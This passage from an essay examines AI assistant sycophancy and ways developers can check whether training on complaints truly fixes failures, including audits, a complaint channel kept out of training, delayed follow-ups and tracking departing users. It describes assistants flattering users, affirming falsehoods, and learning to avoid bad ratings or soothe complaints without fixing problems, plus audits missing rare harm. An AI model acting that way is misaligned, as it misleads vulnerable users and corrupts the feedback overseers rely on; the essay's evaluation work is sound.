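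Those who valued the behaviour often described trauma, low self-esteem or having nobody else to talk to. Some said a chatbot's reassurance had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. One user compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. Other users found the praise irritating, or said it made every answer untrustworthy. One gave up a project built on ChatGPT's encouragement after realising the praise was empty.

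A developer who removes flattery should therefore expect new complaints. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold. They propose that AI companies offer an optional mode trained and judged on longer-term results, such as progress towards goals and less regret. Users could choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and they could always overrule its objections.

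That seems a reasonable way to handle tone, but it doesn't settle what to do about false statements. A grieving person may want a gentle answer, and a developer has no good reason to call that a fault. But wanting gentleness doesn't mean wanting to be told that a useless treatment works. A developer should therefore separate warmth from agreement with anything untrue or dangerous before counting flattery as a failure. Some cases will be hard to classify, such as praise for a mediocre poem.

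### Comparing complaints with audited failures

Suppose a company's office assistant draws 10 complaints per 100 tasks. The company trains it on those complaints, and complaints fall to 5 per 100 tasks. To find out why, the company has auditors check a random sample of tasks from before and after the training, using the full record of what the assistant did. In the sample from before the training, they find 20 failures per 100 tasks.

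| Per 100 tasks | Before | After, if the fix is real | After, if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Audited failures | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Share of failures that led to a complaint | 50% | 50% | 25% |

If failures have also halved, the assistant has improved. If there are still 20, it hasn't improved, and people are complaining half as much about the same number of failures. They may no longer notice the failures, or the assistant's apologies may persuade them not to complain.

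The result could also be in between, with the auditors finding 15 failures. If people still complained about half of them, the company would receive 7.5 complaints. It receives 5, so fixing problems accounts for only half of the fall in complaints.

Small audits can't distinguish these cases reliably. If the company checks 100 tasks from each period and finds 20 failures and then 10, the true drop could plausibly be from almost zero to about 20 failures per 100 tasks. Checking 400 tasks from each period, with the same failure rates, would narrow that range to about 5 to 15. At 15 minutes a task, this would take 200 hours. The company could use a language model to check more tasks, but people would need to recheck some of them because the model can miss subtle steering.

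Random audits also often miss rare harm. If a model mistreats only the most susceptible 2% of users, a random sample of 100 users would usually include only one or two of them, and 13% of the time it would include none. If something happens in one conversation in 1,300, a random sample of 1,000 would miss it 46% of the time. The company can check extra conversations about relationships, health and other subjects where people are easily harmed, but that means reading some of the most private things users write. Anthropic avoided that by having software summarise groups of similar conversations, although it found that the summaries weren't always accurate.

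Auditors also can't see what happened after a conversation ended, and they need a rule for what counts as a failure. If that rule counts all praise as harmless, the audit will miss flattery. Still, a company that can run only one check should probably choose an audit, because it doesn't rely on users noticing what went wrong.

### Keeping one complaint channel out of training

The company should also choose at least one way for people to complain, such as emails to customer support, and never train on those complaints. If thumbs-down ratings halve after training but the emails keep arriving at the same rate, the assistant may have learned to avoid bad ratings without fixing much of what people complained about. In April 2025, public complaints served as roughly this kind of check for OpenAI.

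The separate channel should attract a different kind of judgement from the thumbs-down button, preferably from people who have had time to think, and users need an easy way to find it. Setting aside a random tenth of the thumbs-down ratings would not be enough, because flattery that stops people from pressing the button would reduce that tenth as much as the rest.

The company can also select for fewer emails without ever training on them, if it tests 20 versions of the assistant and always releases the one that draws the fewest. It can still read the emails to find problems, but it should not use the number of emails to choose between versions.

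This check is easy to run, but the company can't train on the emails, which are some of its best training material because they often explain what went wrong. Few people write them, so a small change in quality may not show up. The check also misses failures that nobody noticed and flattery that everyone enjoyed.

### Asking again after a delay

To catch regret, the company can pick conversations at random and ask the users about them again a few weeks later. It should include users who were happy at the time, since their opinions might have worsened. Asking something specific, such as whether the advice worked or whether the user would send the same message again, is probably more useful than asking for another rating.

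The main drawback is that this takes time. OpenAI's update reached everyone in two days, too quickly for anyone to learn whether it had given bad advice about a job or a marriage. A company could give a new version to a small random group first, leave similar users on the old one, and wait a month before releasing it more widely. That would slow every release, including the good ones, and many users would ignore the follow-up question.

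Some harm will still go unreported. Anthropic's users with false beliefs kept giving good ratings, and there is no particular reason to think they would have changed their minds a month later. To find false beliefs, the company has to check whether what the assistant told people was true.

### Following up on people who leave

Complaints and audited failures can both fall even if the assistant doesn't improve. Suppose 2,000 people each give it one task a week. Of these, 1,200 bring invoices in English, which it always handles correctly, and 800 bring invoices in other languages, half of which it gets wrong. It therefore fails 400 tasks a week, or 20 per 100. If half of those failures lead to complaints, the company receives 10 complaints per 100 tasks.

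Now suppose that 500 of the 800 people with foreign invoices give up and leave. The other 300 have 150 failures and make 75 complaints. With 1,500 tasks a week in total, that is 10 failures and 5 complaints per 100 tasks. The real fix gave the same rates, but here the assistant is just as bad at foreign invoices as before.

The company can discover this by giving the new version a random sample of the old tasks. It would still fail about 20 of every 100. This test works well for invoices, but less well for long conversations, because what a user says later depends on how the assistant answered earlier.

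The developer should also record how many people stop using the assistant, compare departure rates between groups randomly given different versions, and ask a sample of those who left why. Some of the Reddit users who disliked ChatGPT's flattery had switched to another chatbot. But people who have left are hard to reach, and many will have left for reasons unrelated to quality, such as finishing a project.

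Some of the people who stay may also wish they could leave. About 1.4% of the Reddit discussion was about addiction or something like it, and one user said they came to value the chatbot's flattery because they were lonely, then tried to stop.
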